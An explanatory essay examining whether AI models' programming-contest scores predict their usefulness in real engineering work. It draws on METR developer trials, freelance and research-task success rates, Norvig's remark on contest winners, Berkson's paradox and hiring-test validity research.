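METR (2025) found that developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools weren't useful in general. It had recently found that AI systems could complete test tasks that take people one to two hours, so AI did well on those tasks even though it slowed developers down in projects they knew.

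The trial can't show whether models with higher contest scores save more time, because it compared work done with AI to work done without it and didn't assign developers to different models. It does show that an assistant can be good at programming problems and still slow its users down, because they have to explain the task, wait for an answer and check the result.

METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, they took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

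METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the other six, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks, and the measured saving is 5 hours out of 70, or about 7%.

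Other problems affected the measurements. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. As METR's maintainer study showed, code can need considerable work after it passes its tests, so finishing a task faster doesn't necessarily mean a developer was more productive.

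METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Recruiting would be easier for a study comparing several models, because nobody would have to work without AI, though it might still lose developers who strongly preferred one model.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found an average time saving of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to make much quicker. The estimate for the developer who gained the most was 25%, though the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. Usefulness therefore varied with the task even for one group of developers at one time, and a single contest score for a model can't reflect that variation.

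Surveys give much larger figures. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were different and speed isn't the same as value, but the developers in that trial had wrongly believed that AI sped them up. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result.

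### Freelance projects and research tasks

Other measures of real work track how often an AI system can do a whole job without human help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced one based on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in areas such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Human judges decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

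The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In the early results, GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects, although it had excelled on the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems. Many of the projects require drawings, video or sound, so the result reflects computer work in general more than software engineering. The later improvement on these projects could not have shown up in the ICPC results, because OpenAI's system had already solved all twelve problems in 2025. It is also hard to check whether contest skill explains the differences among the 2026 models, because the reports on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra included no contest scores.

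OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that is closer to programming. It estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Period | Success without help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79 |
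| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25 |
| Any task of two to four human hours | March | 23 |
| Any task of two to four human hours | October | 46 |
| Any task of four to eight human hours | March | 13 |
| Any task of four to eight human hours | October | 35 |

The gap between 79% and 25% is striking because the same company's agents did both kinds of work in the same months. That year, the company's systems also beat the finalists at AtCoder, but their contest score would be the same whichever task a researcher had in mind. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as a failure at core software engineering. However, code for serving models is a specialised field, and researchers may give agents harder tasks there. The figures show that success varies by task, but not which skill is missing.

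OpenAI cautioned that the improvement between March and October may partly reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks in both months. If monitoring rises from 20% of the work to 60%, and serving makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

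A success rate can also miss faults that people notice when they work with the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Contest problems hardly test this judgement, because the problem setters have already decided which question is worth answering.

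### Peter Norvig's remark about contest winners

Employers have long faced a similar question about people. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Berksons paradox* (2015) recounts his suggestion that winners were used to finding a quick solution and moving on. People still cite the remark as evidence that contests measure the wrong thing.

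According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), a team at Google used data from the mid-2000s to build a statistical model of which employee characteristics predicted good performance, and taking part in programming contests received a negative score. In a model like this, a negative score can mean that contestants did worse than employees who matched them on the other characteristics, not necessarily that they did worse than other employees overall. Those characteristics might include things that contestants also tend to be good at.

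Norvig later withdrew the claim. He explained that the correlation had been real in a small early set of data but went away when Google gathered more. He concluded instead that with data on many rare events, some will show a correlation by chance, and people can then make up a story to explain it. If a team tests 100 characteristics that have no effect, about five will look significant at the 5% level.

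Before the correction, several people had pointed out that even a real correlation among Google's employees would be weak evidence about programmers in general. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively* (2015) observes that the claim can't be true of the whole population, since most people can't program at all. Google's employees are also not a random sample, because Google chose them and may have considered contest results in doing so.

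Suppose each job applicant has two ratings of 1, 2 or 3, one for contest skill and one for other skills. All nine combinations are equally common, so the ratings are independent. A company hires everyone whose ratings add up to at least 4.

| Contest skill | Other skills, all applicants | Average | Other skills, those hired | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
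| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

In an example of Berkson's paradox, contest skill is unrelated to other skills among all applicants but has a correlation of −0.5 with them among those hired. This is because the company accepts weak contestants only if they are excellent at everything else.

The same selection can hide a real benefit of contest skill. Suppose performance at work equals contest skill plus twice the other skills. Applicants with contest skills of 1, 2 and 3 would perform at 5, 6 and 7 on average, so contest skill helps. But those hired from each group would average 7, and a study of employees would find no relation between contest skill and performance. If other skills counted three times as much as contest skill, the averages among those hired would be 10, 9.5 and 9, and contest skill would appear to reduce performance.

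*How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) suggests that Google found a negative correlation between contest success and job performance probably because it gave contests more weight in hiring than they deserved. Contest success may still have been a good sign in an applicant. Norvig's correction removes the need to explain a negative correlation, but the near-zero correlation that replaced it was also measured only among Google's employees, so it is compatible with a positive one among applicants.

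### How well work samples predict job performance

Personnel researchers have studied many kinds of hiring test, including work samples, in which applicants do part of the job. A programmer, for example, might fix a bug in a real codebase. Repository tasks resemble work samples, while contest problems are closer to tests of reasoning or specialised knowledge.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, compared the evidence for the validity of hiring tests, meaning the correlation between test results and performance at work.

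| Hiring method | Validity |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 |

An influential 1998 review had estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for cognitive ability tests. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when a company hires only people who do well on a test. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.25 with performance among employees. If their scores are two-thirds as spread out as the applicants', the standard correction raises the correlation to 0.36. But many studies test current employees who were not hired based on that test. Their scores may be 90% as spread out as the applicants', in which case the correction should raise the correlation only to 0.28.

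A validity of 0.33 is useful but modest. If the scores follow a bell curve and an employer picks the better scorer of two random applicants, that person will also be the better performer about 61% of the time. Personnel research gives no reason to expect a single repository benchmark to be more reliable for choosing between two AI models.

The similar figures for work samples and cognitive tests are surprising because only work samples resemble the job. Apparently, a test given to people can be quite unlike the work and still predict job performance about as well as a more realistic test. If the same were true of AI models, contest scores might predict engineering performance about as well as repository scores.

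### Why a relation found in people may not hold in models

Hiring tests can be narrow partly because employers can assume that applicants have many other skills. An applicant who solves the shortest-path problem can almost certainly also open a file, remember yesterday's meeting and ask the manager what the routes should minimise. Evaluators have to check a model for each of these abilities. One base model in the JetBrains experiments could write most of the Django methods when asked directly, but rarely managed it when it had to open the file itself.

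Different abilities tend to be more strongly correlated in people than in models, and LiveCodeBench Pro showed this even within contests. One good result is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

A contest result may also reflect a person's character. People who spend their evenings on contest problems usually enjoy programming and are willing to practise, and both traits are useful to an employer. A model doesn't choose what it trains on, so its high score isn't similar evidence of motivation. The score may instead reflect the developer's priorities. NVIDIA, for example, collected 22,000 contest problems for its Olympiad system. Few people could work through that many, so a model may owe to specialised training a score that would suggest general talent in a person.

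Some of these differences may shrink as developers train models on a wider range of work. A general model that wins contests, uses tools reliably and asks sensible questions would be more like the human applicants for whom narrow tests work reasonably well. Researchers could find out whether contest scores have become better predictors for such models only by comparing the scores with the models' results at work.

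The selection effect in the hiring example can also occur with models. If a company releases a model only when its combined contest and repository scores are high enough, some released models will be excellent at contests and mediocre at repository work, and others will be the reverse. The two abilities would then seem to conflict, even if they were unrelated across all the models the company had trained. A customer who compares only the leaders on an overall ranking makes the same kind of selection, and can't tell from those few models whether contest skill is useful in engineering.
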